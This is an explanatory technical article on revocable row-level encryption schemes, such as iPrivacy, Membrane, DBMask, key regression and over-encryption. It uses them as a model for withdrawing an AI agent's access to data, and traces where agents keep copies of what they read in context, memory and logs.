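# Row-level encryption with revocable keys as a model for withdrawing an AI system's access to data and tools

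## What does it mean to grant and revoke access, and where does an AI agent keep what it reads?

Row-level encryption protects a database by encrypting each row, such as one patient's record, with its own secret key. A person or program with the key to a row can read only that row. The owner of the data grants access by handing out keys and revokes it by withdrawing them, after which attempts to read the row fail. Computer scientists designed such schemes for people who share records through storage companies they do not fully trust. The schemes could also serve as a model for AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can read data and use tools. An organisation that gives an agent access to its records will eventually want to revoke some of it.

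Official guidance on granting and revoking AI agents' access is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to issue, update and revoke keys for agents. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the title now has "SI" in place of "AI"), is run by NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. It offers a summary of the replies and still lists the project as soliciting comments.

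### Encryption and keys

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext), and decryption turns it back. Both need an algorithm, which may be public, and a key, a string of bits that must stay secret. NIST's *Special Publication 800-175B*, a guide to cryptography for US federal agencies, bases the security of encrypted data on the secrecy of the key. Keys can therefore be used for access control. If access depends only on the key, whoever controls the key controls who can read the data, wherever the ciphertext is stored.

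A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the symmetric algorithm that NIST prefers for new products, works with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Symmetric algorithms are fast, but the two parties must first find a way to share the key, and the number of keys grows quickly with the number of parties. If each pair among 1,000 parties has its own key, there are 499,500 keys.

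A public-key pair is two related keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key decrypts it, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A thousand parties therefore need only a thousand pairs. Public-key algorithms are much slower than symmetric ones, so practical systems encrypt the data with a symmetric key and then encrypt that short key with the recipient's public key. In row-level encryption, the symmetric key is the row key. A row key encrypted with a recipient's public key is called a wrapped key, and only that recipient can recover the row key from it.

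### Control by a gatekeeper and control by keys

Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent is allowed to read the rows of three patients, Ada, Ben and Chloe. The clinic can enforce this permission in two quite different ways.

The clinic can use the database program as a gatekeeper, storing the rows in a form the program can read and having it check a rule whenever someone asks for data. SQL, the standard language for databases, has the commands GRANT and REVOKE for giving and removing privileges, usually on whole tables or columns. Row-level security controls access to individual rows. *Row Security Policies*, a chapter in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, describes a true-or-false test that the database normally applies to each row before it applies the conditions in the user's own query. Rows that fail the test do not appear in the result. If the owner turns on row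 security without writing a rule, ordinary users get no rows. For the clinic, the test could be whether a separate access table lists this reader beside this patient. To revoke Ben's row, the clinic deletes one line of the access table.

Even this simple kind of revocation can fail, because a reader may have access by several routes. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) explains that a list of permitted users for every record is hard to maintain, so organisations tend to attach permissions to roles and assign people to the roles. A user can read whatever any of their roles can read. If the clinic's agent has both a scheduling role and a front-desk role, removing Ben's row from one of them leaves it readable through the other. A similar problem arises when users pass privileges on to each other. According to PostgreSQL's manual page for *REVOKE*, the CASCADE option extends a revocation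 to everyone who received the privilege from the user losing it, but a person who also received it from someone else keeps it. A query already in progress can also expose data when a rule consults a second table, because the query can test a reader's old permissions and return a row's new contents. PostgreSQL's chapter gives the example of an administrator who demotes a user and edits a secret row in the same transaction.

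A gatekeeper also controls only the requests that pass through it. In PostgreSQL, superusers (administrators with full rights) always bypass row security, and a table's owner normally does too. Anyone who copies the database files to another machine can bypass the rule and read the rows there, unless the clinic has also encrypted the files.

Key-based access control assumes that the wrong people may well get hold of the stored data. In *iPrivacy*, Damiani, Pagano and Pagano (2015) built a system for sharing records through a cloud service that the records' owner does not trust. Each shared row stays encrypted in transit and in storage, even on the reader's own computer, and permitted readers fetch their keys from a central server. To revoke a reader's access, the owner deletes that reader's key from the server. The design allows the reader to keep the ciphertext, since the owner might restore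 access later.

With a gatekeeper, the clinic must trust the database program and everyone who administers it. With keys, the people who run the storage can copy and back up the rows without being able to read them. Keys still require some trust. Damiani and colleagues rely on their server to follow the protocol, and they concede that a reader who has saved the decrypted text keeps it. Both methods act when someone asks to read, but much of what matters for an AI agent happens afterward.

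### Where an agent keeps what it reads

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. The model cannot query a database by itself. It writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again.

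This text is the context. Ben's row enters it as an ordinary tool result, in plaintext because the model could not use it encrypted. Isabella He (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, lists tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages as what accumulates there. The software normally sends the accumulated text to the model again at each step, so the model may process Ben's row dozens of times in a session, although the database released it only once.

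Contexts have a maximum length, and models recall details less reliably as the text grows, so developers move material out of the context. In compaction, the model summarises a nearly full context, and the software starts a new one from the summary. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Developers also let agents write notes to a file and read them back later. These records, which the software keeps outside the model and feeds into later contexts, are the agent's memory.

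Commercial memory software does the same thing more systematically. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the cycle in products such as mem0. When new messages arrive, the software looks up related memories and gives them to a model along with the messages. The model then writes new memories, which may be single facts, corrections of older facts or summaries of a session. The software stores each memory with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that a search can find similar texts. Later searches bring the memories back into new contexts. In a test on long conversations, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue. Because the model works partly from older memories, a detail about Ben can pass from a message into one summary and then into another, and the memory store has no record of how it got there.

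All of these are derived copies, meaning anything the agent or its software writes or computes from a row. They complicate deletion even when everyone agrees to it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) finds that a user who wants to delete information from a chatbot with long-term memory cannot do so just by removing their own message, because the model's replies may repeat or paraphrase the information and stored summaries may condense it.

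A search index can enforce access rules itself. Zhong and colleagues applied role-based rules to databases of embeddings. Searching everything and then discarding the forbidden results is slow, while building a separate index for each role took 27 times the storage in their experiments. Their compromise answered queries up to six times faster than PostgreSQL's row-level security and used 1.4 times the storage. But their rules apply to whole documents, and a summary of Ada, Ben and Chloe is one document with three sources, so a rule about Ben's row does not determine who may read it. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a given user may see the combined answer.

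Less visible copies collect in files and logs. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a design that discards most of what a session produces, including temporary files, changes the user never approved, the model's written reasoning, records of every tool call, failed attempts and the raw data. Ordinary storage also keeps copies. Deleted rows can remain in unused parts of a database file, deleted embeddings can remain in the index file, and backups hold everything. *Forget the Lineage* reports, from a reading of the code, that mem0 version 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

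An agent can also leave work to be done later. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on information from earlier sessions. They argue that this information includes not only memory in the usual sense but also lists of unfinished tasks, conditions that trigger later actions, stored credentials, records shared with other agents, and effects in the outside world such as payments and sent messages. The distinction is useful for a queued message, because once the agent has written the text and chosen the time, the program that sends it needs access to the messaging service and has no reason to open the patient's row again.

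An agent may also pass what it reads to other agents. A main agent often hands parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own context, and its instructions to them may include anything it has read. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a sub-agent then returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the main agent.

Reading a row does not normally change a model's weights. Ben's data can reach them only if a developer later trains a model on the session transcript. Whatever the model learns from the row is then spread over many numbers, with no separate entry for Ben that anyone could look up. Ding and colleagues contrast this with a database, where an administrator can simply delete a row.

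### Three aims of revocation

At noon the clinic withdraws the agent's access to Ben's row. By then the agent has the row in its context and has written a summary of all three patients. A message to Ben is queued for 15:00, and the session transcript has been selected for a later training run. Suppose the revocation works as designed, so every new request for Ben's row fails. Whether that achieves what the clinic wanted depends on what it meant by "revoking", a word people use for at least three aims.

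The most modest aim is to stop future reads. The agent should not be able to fetch Ben's row again or see changes the clinic makes to it after noon. A gatekeeper and a key scheme both address this directly, and GRANT, REVOKE and row keys are designed for it.

The clinic may also want to stop the agent from taking any future action based on Ben's data. Under a rule that Ding and colleagues call "authority monotonicity", a stored record may influence an action only while a current, unrevoked permission allows it. Something would then have to check the 15:00 message against the clinic's noon decision before it went out. Refusing to release the row at noon does not perform that check. The survey found that only 72 of its 435 works addressed what permits stored information to influence an action.

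The most demanding aim is to remove the effects of past reads. For information the agent has stored, this is what Ding and colleagues call deletion propagation, the requirement that a deletion reach every summary, embedding and other copy made from the original. For actions, it requires a link from each action back to the records that prompted it, so that someone can find what needs repair. Only 27 of the surveyed works offered any way to roll back an agent's state. These counts come from the researchers' own classification of a selected literature, and they measure how often researchers have taken up a problem, not how often deployed products fail at it.

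Which aim applies depends on why the clinic acted. If Ben has moved to a colleague's list and the agent no longer needs the row, stopping future reads may be enough. If the clinic has discovered that the row contains another patient's telephone number, the message at 15:00 is the urgent concern, and the summary needs correcting. If Ben has asked the clinic to erase the data, the clinic has to consider whether to erase it from the context, the summary and the training selection, as well as any logs and backups.

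The aims can also conflict. To find and remove the effects of a read, the clinic needs records of what the agent read and wrote, and those records may themselves contain Ben's data. Ding and colleagues describe the same tension in logs that nobody can alter, which make an agent's history easy to audit but also make it hard to honour a genuine request for erasure. Stopping every action that concerns Ben is also risky, because the message in the queue might tell him that his appointment has moved.

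## How does row-level encryption grant and revoke access to data?

In a key-based scheme, revocation depends on where the keys are and how often a reader has to fetch them. If a reader must request the key each time, the owner can have the next request refused, but this doesn't work once the reader holds the key.

### One key for each row

iPrivacy, the system built by Damiani and colleagues, is a simple example of the first arrangement. Each user runs a small database on their own computer. The rows that the user owns are there in plaintext, and only rows received from other people are encrypted. The central server that stores the keys, called the Synchronizer, is the key service in this design. It also works as a mailbox, holding encrypted rows until their readers collect them. A thief who takes a reader's disk gets received rows without their keys. An intruder on the Synchronizer finds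 only encrypted rows and wrapped keys.

*A Distributed Approach to Privacy on the Cloud* (Pagano, 2011), the doctoral thesis behind the system, describes one intended use, in which a family doctor shares patients' records with specialists. A radiologist should not see psychotherapy notes, a psychologist should not see X-rays, and the doctor may want to end a specialist's access when the treatment is over. Suppose Ben's clinic shares his row with a radiologist.

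To grant access, the clinic's software generates a new AES row key and wraps it with the radiologist's public key. It then digitally signs the wrapped key to prove that it came from the clinic, and deposits the key and signature at the Synchronizer. The Synchronizer checks the signature and stores the wrapped key.

The clinic's software sends the row separately. It removes any fields the radiologist should not see, encrypts the rest with the row key, signs it and sends it to the Synchronizer. The radiologist's program collects new rows from time to time, saves them, still encrypted, on its own disk, and removes them from the mailbox. The radiologist now has Ben's row but cannot read it. To decrypt it, the program requests the wrapped key, recovers the row key with the radiologist's private key, and uses the row key on the row.

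In the prototype, one row key serves all the readers of a row, and the owner's software wraps it separately for each of them. The clinic can therefore revoke the radiologist's access to Ben's row without affecting his physiotherapist's by deleting only the radiologist's wrapped key from the Synchronizer. Nothing changes on the radiologist's computer until the program next requests the key. The Synchronizer then has none to send, and the program may delete the encrypted row.

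The owner's software also generates a new row key whenever the owner changes a row. If the clinic edits Ben's row after the revocation, it can wrap the new key for the physiotherapist alone. A radiologist who secretly saved the old row key could not decrypt the new version with it.

### When the deletion takes effect

The prototype uses HyperSQL, an open-source database that can hold its tables in main memory and save them to disk as a text file of SQL commands. Damiani and colleagues modified the parts that read and write this file. In the file, a row the user owns is an ordinary command to insert data, while a received row is a line such as "$27@5DAAAED5...", where 27 identifies the key to request and the rest is ciphertext. In an earlier version, they encrypted each field separately and left the row's identifier readable. They dropped this design partly because an attacker could learn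 the identifiers, the table's name and the number of rows.

When the program opens the database, it reads the file line by line. At each encrypted line, it requests the key, decrypts the whole line and loads the row into memory like any other. If no key is available, it skips the line. After loading, queries run on the plaintext in memory, and the program can read a row without contacting the Synchronizer again.

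A row already in memory should therefore stay readable until the program next loads the database. If the radiologist opens the database at eight in the morning and the clinic deletes the key to Ben's row at noon, the row should remain visible all afternoon and disappear at the next start. This is an inference from the design, and Damiani and colleagues did not test what happens to a row that is in use when its owner revokes access. Pagano's description of the receiving program supports the inference, because the program keeps the row key and the decrypted row only in main memory and has only the encrypted row after a restart. So a program that runs for a month without restarting could keep its access for that month.

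The program encrypts each received row again before writing it to disk, using a key it fetches from the Synchronizer. If it saved after noon, it would find no key for Ben's row, so a working product would need a rule for rows whose keys disappear between loading and saving.

Fetching keys at load time also means that a key service failure has much the same effect as a revocation. If the Synchronizer is unreachable when the radiologist opens the database, every shared row is missing for that session. However, the prototype treats the two cases differently on disk, keeping an encrypted row if the key request failed because of a communication problem.

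Pagano also tried sending the wrapped keys and encrypted rows as Gmail messages instead of through the purpose-built server. This made it easier to test the system with many users, but the email protocol did not let senders delete messages they had already sent. Pagano therefore moved revocation to the receiver's program. Revocation then works only if the software of the person losing access carries it out, so the clinic needs a server on which it can delete the key itself.

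### What the benchmark measured

Damiani and colleagues compared their modified database with the original HyperSQL. They tested databases of 1,000 to 500,000 records of about 200 bytes, sharing 20% of the records in one set of tests and 40% in the other. The test program created the database, filled it, shared some of the records, received records from another user and opened the result. The original HyperSQL shared no records but ended up with the same number.

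The percentage overhead fell quickly as the databases grew, to around 10% at 100,000 records in both sets of tests. The total time rose in proportion to the number of records. Nearly all the extra delay came when the program opened the database. After that, the modified version was as fast as the original, as expected, since both were searching plaintext in memory.

These results show that the encryption itself takes little time. They are much weaker evidence about a real deployment, because the test used only two clients and ran them on the same computer as the Synchronizer. Damiani and colleagues used one computer to keep communication delays out of the measurement, although they also say that the system's delay depends closely on communication with the Synchronizer. Opening a database of 100,000 records, 20% of them shared, takes 20,000 key requests. If each request took 20 milliseconds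 over the internet and the program made them one after another, the requests alone would take nearly seven minutes. Fetching keys in batches would avoid most of this delay, and Pagano's email version did collect all its messages in a single session.

The number of keys is itself a problem. Sharing 20,000 rows with five readers each takes 100,000 wrapped keys, and the owner must create another set whenever the rows change. Damiani and colleagues acknowledge that row-level encryption can require a key for every row of every table, and they point to methods that use one key for all rows with the same permitted readers, or that tie keys to a reader's identity or attributes.

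### Keys that open every row meeting a condition

An owner can avoid handing out keys row by row if a single short key opens all the rows that satisfy a rule. *Membrane* (Kumar, Yagati and colleagues, 2025) does this for data lakes, which are large stores of files that analysts copy to separate machines to study. The owner encrypts the tables before storing them. An analyst downloads a table, decrypts the part that their key opens, and analyzes the plaintext with any software they like. An intruder in the storage system gets only ciphertext, unless they also have an analyst's key. The rules are SQL conditions. In one example, from a demonstration by the pharmaceutical company Eisai, each analyst may see only patients from certain US states.

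The owner begins with one random 128-bit table key and computes all the keys that encrypt the data from it. The tool for this is a pseudorandom function (PRF), which takes a secret key and an input and always gives the same output for the same pair. To anyone without the key, the output looks random. With "‖" for joining two inputs, the formulas are:

row key = PRF(table key, partition number ‖ row number)

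cell key = PRF(row key, column number)

Each cell is encrypted with its own key. The owner has to remember only the table key, from which all the row and cell keys can be computed. Anyone who has a row key can compute the keys to all the cells in that row, but not the table key or the keys to other rows.

The next step is to give an analyst the right row keys without listing them. Suppose the clinic wants to share whole rows according to the patient's clinician. Ben is a patient of Dr Lund, while Ada and Chloe see Dr Okafor. The clinic first sets up what Kumar and colleagues call a view family, which is a rule with a blank in it, such as "all rows where the clinician is ___". The family gets its own random key, from which the software computes three more kinds of key:

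predicate key = PRF(family key, number of the condition)

selection key of a row = PRF(predicate key, the row's own value)

view key = PRF(predicate key, the permitted value)

The selection key for Ben's row and the view key for Dr Lund's patients are identical because both come from the value "Lund". Beside each row, the clinic stores a copy of the row key encrypted with PRF(selection key, 0). An analyst with the "Lund" view key can compute PRF(view key, 0), recover the row key for Ben's row and decrypt its cells. The analyst can't decrypt Ada's row this way because its selection key came from "Okafor". If the rule covers only some columns, the software adds another key for each row that gives access only to the cell keys for those columns.

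The condition's number gives each condition its own predicate key, so the same value produces different view keys under different conditions. Suppose a family has one condition on the patient's surname and another on the clinician. If the software computed view keys directly from the family key, the key for patients called Lund would also open the rows of Dr Lund's patients.

A family whose rule has a blank for US states covers a possible grant for each of the 2⁵⁰ sets of states, and it needs only one addition to each row. The owner can combine conditions with "and" by treating each pair of values as one value, but the number of keys then multiplies, since two clinicians and three towns make six pairs. For ranges, the software divides the numbers into blocks. Among the numbers 0 to 7, for example, it can cover 0 to 4 with one key for the block 0 to 3 and another for the number 4.

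Because the clinician column is encrypted, an analyst cannot see which rows to try decrypting. With hundreds of view keys and millions of rows, trying every key on every row would be very slow. Membrane attaches a short tag to each row, which an analyst with the right view key can predict. The tag depends on the selection key and on how many earlier rows in the partition used the same key, so it changes each time. If it depended on the key alone, Ada and Chloe would have the same tag, which would reveal that they share a clinician. In tests, the tags made decryption between 1.3 and more than 50,000 times faster, with the largest gains for complicated conditions that match few rows.

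Kumar and colleagues tested the system on New York taxi records, a standard set of sales data and synthetic medical records. A server with 52 processor cores decrypted an analyst's view of 200 GB of patient data in 2 to 15 seconds when the data was already in memory. Downloading and decrypting together took 30 to 100 seconds. On a cluster of 16 machines, the first query of a session took up to about 20 times as long as without encryption, and later queries ran at roughly normal speed because they used the decrypted copy. The increase in storage was more lasting. Encrypted data does not compress, so the encrypted tables were about ten times the size of the compressed originals, and the extra columns for a view family could double that.

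Unlike iPrivacy, Membrane has no key service. This matters for revocation because an analyst who holds a view key can open matching rows without asking anyone, and the owner has no stored key to delete. Kumar and colleagues considered a trusted server that would decrypt data on request. It was faster than Membrane in their tests, but they rejected it because it would always have to be available and would be an obvious target for attack. They say only that revocation in Membrane is possible "in principle", through lazy revocation. The clinic could also block the analyst's account from the storage system, but it would then rely on a gatekeeper again.

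A view key also opens rows added after the owner issues it. If a new patient joins Dr Lund's list tomorrow, the analyst can read the new row with today's key. This saves the owner work, but it grants wider access than a list of rows would, and that access keeps widening until the owner changes the family key.

### Keys tied to a reader's attributes

A third design grants access based on conditions that readers must meet. *DBMask* (Nabeel, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a patient table in which some rows are open to all doctors and others to doctors or nurses above a certain level of seniority. Users who satisfy the same combination of conditions form a group, and each group has a key. If several groups may read a row, the software encrypts it once with a master key that any of the group keys can unlock.

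Users receive a secret for each of their attributes, such as "role = doctor", but never these keys. A proxy server run by the data's owner sits between the users and the cloud database. When a user sends a query, the proxy rewrites it for the encrypted database and fetches the encrypted results. It then computes the keys from the user's secrets and some public information, decrypts the results and sends them to the user.

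To remove a doctor, the owner deletes that doctor's secret and recomputes the public information. The remaining doctors' secrets still lead to the same group key, but the deleted secret no longer does. The owner does not have to re-encrypt any data or contact the other doctors. Sarfraz, Nabeel and colleagues (2016) found in *DBMask*, a later version of the system, that the time for such a change rose with the number of groups but not with the size of the database. Changing the access rule itself required re-encrypting all the affected data, which took time in proportion to the size of the tables.

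Leaving the data encrypted under its old key is safe only as long as nobody outside the proxy has learned that key. DBMask acknowledges that someone who breaks into the proxy can obtain the keys of users who are logged in. It proposes issuing new secrets without re-encrypting the data. The intruder could then no longer use the stolen secrets, but one who had copied a group key could still decrypt any row encrypted with it.

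### Searching rows that the database cannot read

A conventional database finds rows quickly through an index, which keeps values in sorted order. Good encryption hides the order of values and whether two values are equal, so the database cannot build a useful index from the ciphertext. It also has trouble checking rules that link tables, such as a requirement that every appointment belong to an existing patient. Damiani and colleagues describe such rules as almost unusable on encrypted rows in an ordinary database.

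The usual remedy is to store extra information beside each encrypted row. In one method, the owner computes a short code from each value, and several different values share a code so that the server has more difficulty working out the data from how often each code occurs. Someone looking for patients in Ben's town sends the code for the town. The server returns every row with that code, and the reader's program decrypts them and discards the patients from other towns. The method works for exact matches but not for ranges, because the codes do not preserve order. A search for values from 1 to 3 has to become a search for 1, 2 or 3, which is impractical for a long range of dates or prices.

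DBMask stores several encrypted versions of each value. The 2013 version stored two, one for controlling access and one for matching, which doubled the storage. On a standard workload of business transactions, it handled 29 to 31% fewer queries in a given time than unencrypted PostgreSQL. The server could not sort or add up encrypted numbers, so the proxy did both. Nabeel and colleagues report that a simple query with a sum took 6.7 milliseconds instead of 0.45.

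The 2016 version added more columns and offered a choice between security and speed. In the faster setting, the encrypted numbers have the same order as the originals, so the server can sort patients by age, but so can anyone who breaks into it. In the more secure setting, the server cannot compare ages, so the proxy does it instead. When Sarfraz and colleagues tested the faster setting on a set of complex analytical queries, the queries took 1.73 times as long as on ordinary PostgreSQL, and the data took up 3.9 times the space. The more secure setting would presumably be slower, since the proxy has more to do.

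iPrivacy and Membrane avoid most of these difficulties by decrypting first and searching afterwards. Their users can sort, add and combine data freely, because the software is working on plaintext. In Membrane, only the condition that defines a grant has to fit the restrictions of the encryption, and an analyst's own queries can be as complicated as they like. But the plaintext stays in memory for the rest of the session, where deleting a key does not affect it. In DBMask, each query passes through the proxy, which computes the keys again to decrypt the results. A revocation should therefore apply from the reader's next query, once the owner has updated the proxy.

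## What does it cost to revoke a key, and when does it take effect?

Suppose the radiologist's program had saved the key to Ben's row instead of discarding it after use. At noon the clinic deletes the radiologist's wrapped key from the key service. The program can still decrypt the row that afternoon or a year later, because it already has the row key and a copy of the encrypted row on its own disk.

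A 128-bit key is 16 bytes long, so a reader can save the keys to 10,000 rows in 160 kilobytes. A reader who was entitled to all 10,000 rows but looked at only 50 could save every key while they had access and read the other 9,950 rows after losing it. *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (Garrison, Shull and colleagues, 2016) argues that no reasonable security model can assume that readers cannot save their keys.

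Owners can respond to saved keys in several ways that differ in how much work they take and how long the old keys keep working. None of them affects plaintext that a reader has saved.

### Withholding the ciphertext

A saved key is useless without something to decrypt, so the simplest remedy is for the storage server to stop sending rows to the revoked reader. This requires one change to an access list and takes effect at the reader's next request. But the clinic then depends on the server to enforce access again, and the remedy fails if the reader already has the ciphertext, as in iPrivacy, or can get it from a backup or another reader.

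*A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025) uses this remedy as its ordinary form of revocation. A program on a blockchain (a ledger copied across many computers) keeps the list of permissions. When a patient revokes a permission, the program marks it as revoked and refuses the reader's later requests for the record's metadata, but it also publishes that metadata in events. For a stronger guarantee, the patient can re-encrypt the record with a new key and upload it to a new location. Revoked readers cannot open that version.

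### Lazy revocation and key regression

In lazy revocation, the owner uses a new key for anything written after a reader leaves but does not immediately re-encrypt existing rows. An old row gets a new key when someone next edits it. Revocation therefore takes effect row by row, and may never take effect for a row that nobody will edit, such as a ten-year-old X-ray report. *Key Regression* (Fu, Kamara and Kohno, 2006) gives the usual justification that the departing reader could already have saved the old content.

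Lazy revocation leaves the owner with a growing number of keys. If twelve people leave a group over a year, its rows may be encrypted under thirteen different keys. The remaining members need all thirteen, and so does anyone who joins. With key regression, each member needs only one short value. A member can use the current value to compute all the older keys but none of the newer ones.

Fu and colleagues separate the value that members receive, called a member state, from the key that encrypts the data. In one of their constructions, both calculations use AES. Writing AES(k, m) for the encryption of block m with key k:

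previous state = AES(current state, 128 zeros)

current row key = AES(current state, 128 ones)

The owner chooses the last state at random and works backwards to the first, perhaps a million steps. The owner then hands out the states starting with state 1, moving to the next each time someone leaves. Suppose the radiologist leaves while state 3 is in use. The clinic sends state 4 to everyone else and encrypts new rows with the key computed from it. The remaining members can compute state 3 from state 4, so they can still read the older rows. The radiologist can compute states 2 and 1 from state 3, but would have to break AES to compute state 4.

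An earlier file system, Plutus, used the keys themselves as the chain, a method called key rotation. Fu and colleagues found that a former member can test a possible new key by working backwards from it and checking whether the result matches the old key, so the new keys don't look random to that person. Most encryption methods are proved secure only for keys that look random. To show that this can matter, Fu and colleagues combined a secure rotation scheme with a secure encryption method and got a system that encrypted everything with a key of all zeros. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived. In key regression, the row key is on a side branch of the chain, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to any state.

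Key regression mainly saves bandwidth. On a simulated cable modem, an owner with 1,000 keys to distribute could serve 181 readers a second with key regression and 20 by sending all the keys.

### Active revocation

Under active revocation, the owner re-encrypts existing data as soon as a reader loses access. The owner has to download each row, decrypt it, encrypt it with a new key and upload it, and other people cannot use the row in the meantime. Once the new version has replaced the old one, a key the reader saved no longer opens anything in storage, but it still opens any old ciphertext that the reader kept or that survives in a backup.

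*The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (Qin, Li and Lee, 2016) describes REED, a storage system that supports both lazy and active revocation. One intended use is revoking a researcher's access when they leave a genome project. Each file's key is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the current state in a key regression scheme, and REED encrypts that state so that only users on the file's access list can recover it. For a lazy revocation, the file's owner computes the next state and encrypts it for the users on the new list.

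For an active revocation, REED changes the file key and re-encrypts less than 1% of the file. It can do this because it splits each file into chunks of about 8 KB and scrambles each chunk so that recovering the original requires every part of the result. It then encrypts only the last 64 bytes of each scrambled chunk with the file key. In a test with 500 users, a fifth of whom lost access, a lazy revocation took 2.25 seconds and an active one took 3.4 seconds for an 8 GB file. Just sending a file that size over the test network would have taken at least 64 seconds.

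This speed comes with a weakness, because the scrambling uses a separate key for each chunk and those keys stay the same when the file key changes. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a revoked user who saved the chunk keys can still open any chunk that has not changed since. At 32 bytes each, the chunk keys for an 8 GB file take up about 32 MB. REED's active revocation therefore works against a user who saved only the file key, but one who saved the chunk keys has much the same access as after a lazy revocation.

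### A second layer of encryption

The owner can also leave the re-encryption to the storage server without letting it read the data. *Over-encryption* (De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues, 2007) proposes that the owner encrypt each item before uploading it and that the server add an outer layer with its own keys. Readers need both keys. To revoke a reader, the owner sends the server a request, and the server replaces the outer layer with one that only the remaining readers can open. For a 1 GB item, the owner sends a 100-byte request instead of uploading the whole item again.

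Each reader holds just one secret key per layer and computes the others from public values called tokens. With h for a hash function and ⊕ for combining two strings of bits so that repeating the operation undoes it:

token = new key ⊕ h(reader's key, public label of the new key)

A reader computes the hash and combines it with the token to get the new key. The token is useless without the reader's key, so when the permitted readers of an item change, the server can publish a few tokens instead of contacting every reader.

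The scheme depends on the server to carry out the owner's requests and not to help a revoked reader. The server can remove the outer layer of encryption, and a revoked reader may still have the inner key, so together they could decrypt the item. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues do not count this as a risk, because the reader could have saved the item while they had access. That is reasonable for a reader who downloaded everything, but one who looked at only 50 of 10,000 rows could gain the other 9,950 by working with the server.

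The scheme can expose a row to someone who was never allowed to read it. Suppose Ada's and Chloe's rows had the same readers at first, so the clinic gave them the same inner key. If it later lets a pharmacist read only Ada's row, the pharmacist gets the inner key to both, and only the outer layer protects Chloe's. In the faster version of the scheme, the server adds outer layers only when permissions change, so a pharmacist who had already downloaded Chloe's row could now open it without the server's help. In the slower version, every item has an outer layer from the start, so the pharmacist would need that help.

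The table compares the remedies for rows that share one key, assuming the revoked reader saved that key but no plaintext. Readers who keep their access can read all the rows in every case. The last three columns show whether the revoked reader can read them too.

| Remedy | When it takes effect | Old rows | Rows edited later | New rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the wrapped key and do nothing else | Never, for this reader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
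| Withhold the ciphertext | At the reader's next request | Only from a copy obtained elsewhere | Only from a copy obtained elsewhere | Only from a copy obtained elsewhere |
| Lazy revocation | Row by row, at the next edit | Yes | No | No |
| Active revocation | When re-encryption finishes | Only from an old ciphertext | No | No |
| Second layer | When the server replaces the outer layer | Only from an old ciphertext or with the server's help | No, if the owner changes the inner key | No, if the owner uses a new inner key |

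### When one of 50 members leaves

The work needed to change keys depends heavily on how many rows share a key. Suppose 50 people at the clinic may read the same 10,000 rows, and one of them leaves.

If each of the clinic's 10,000 rows has its own key, wrapped separately for each of 50 readers, the key service holds 500,000 wrapped keys. Deleting the leaver's 10,000 is easy. For an active revocation, the clinic must also generate 10,000 new row keys, re-encrypt the rows and wrap each new key for the 49 remaining readers, or 490,000 wrapped keys in total. If all the rows share one key, the clinic still re-encrypts 10,000 rows, but it generates only one new key and wraps it 49 times.

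Rows of 200 bytes, like those in the iPrivacy tests, would total only 2 MB, which AES can encrypt almost instantly. Nearly all the computation is in the public-key wrapping.

With lazy revocation, the clinic re-encrypts nothing at first. Under a shared key, it still wraps the new key for 49 people straight away, but under individual keys it can wait and wrap 49 keys whenever someone edits a row. A system like iPrivacy already generates a new row key at every edit, so lazy revocation adds no extra work.

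A shared key works only while all the rows have the same readers. If the clinic wants to withdraw one person's access to Ben's row alone, it has to re-encrypt that row with its own key and wrap the key for the other 49 readers. This is no more work than under individual keys, but after enough exceptions, the clinic again has a key for nearly every row.

### Measurements on real organisations

Garrison and colleagues studied an arrangement between these two extremes. Each file has its own symmetric key, which is encrypted separately with the public key of each role that may read the file. Each role's private key is encrypted for each of the role's members. The researchers built one version with ordinary public-key encryption and another with identity-based encryption, in which any string, such as a role's name, can serve as a public key.

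Removing a person from a role takes three steps. First, the administrator generates a new key for the role and wraps it for the remaining members. Next, the administrator rewraps the existing file keys with the new role key. Finally, the administrator creates a new key for each file's next edit and wraps it for every role that may read the file. Under lazy re-encryption, a file is not re-encrypted until that edit.

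For the clinic's 50 members and 10,000 rows, with no other role involved, their cost formula gives 49 + 10,000 × 2 = 20,049 public-key encryptions when one member leaves. That would take about two and a half minutes of computation, including the signatures, based on their figures for the fastest of three identity-based schemes. Old file keys accumulate, so the formula gives 30,048 encryptions when a second member leaves.

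Garrison and colleagues intended these designs as a lower bound on the overhead of enforcing such permissions by encryption. They chose the option with less overhead wherever they could and left out the overhead of communication, storage and simultaneous changes. They then simulated a month of administration 100 times for each of six real sets of permissions, which came from a university, US veterans' healthcare, an office server and three firewall systems. Each set had between 35 and 493 users. The simulated administrators made between 0.6 and 2.2 changes a day, of which at most 30% were revocations.

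Removing one user from a role required hundreds or thousands of public-key encryptions on average, while removing one permission required only a few. Removing a user usually took more than 2 seconds of computation on a workstation, and often more than 20 for some of the organisations. Active revocation would have increased the number of file encryptions by less than 1% at the university but by 63% in one firewall system, where each role covered many more files.

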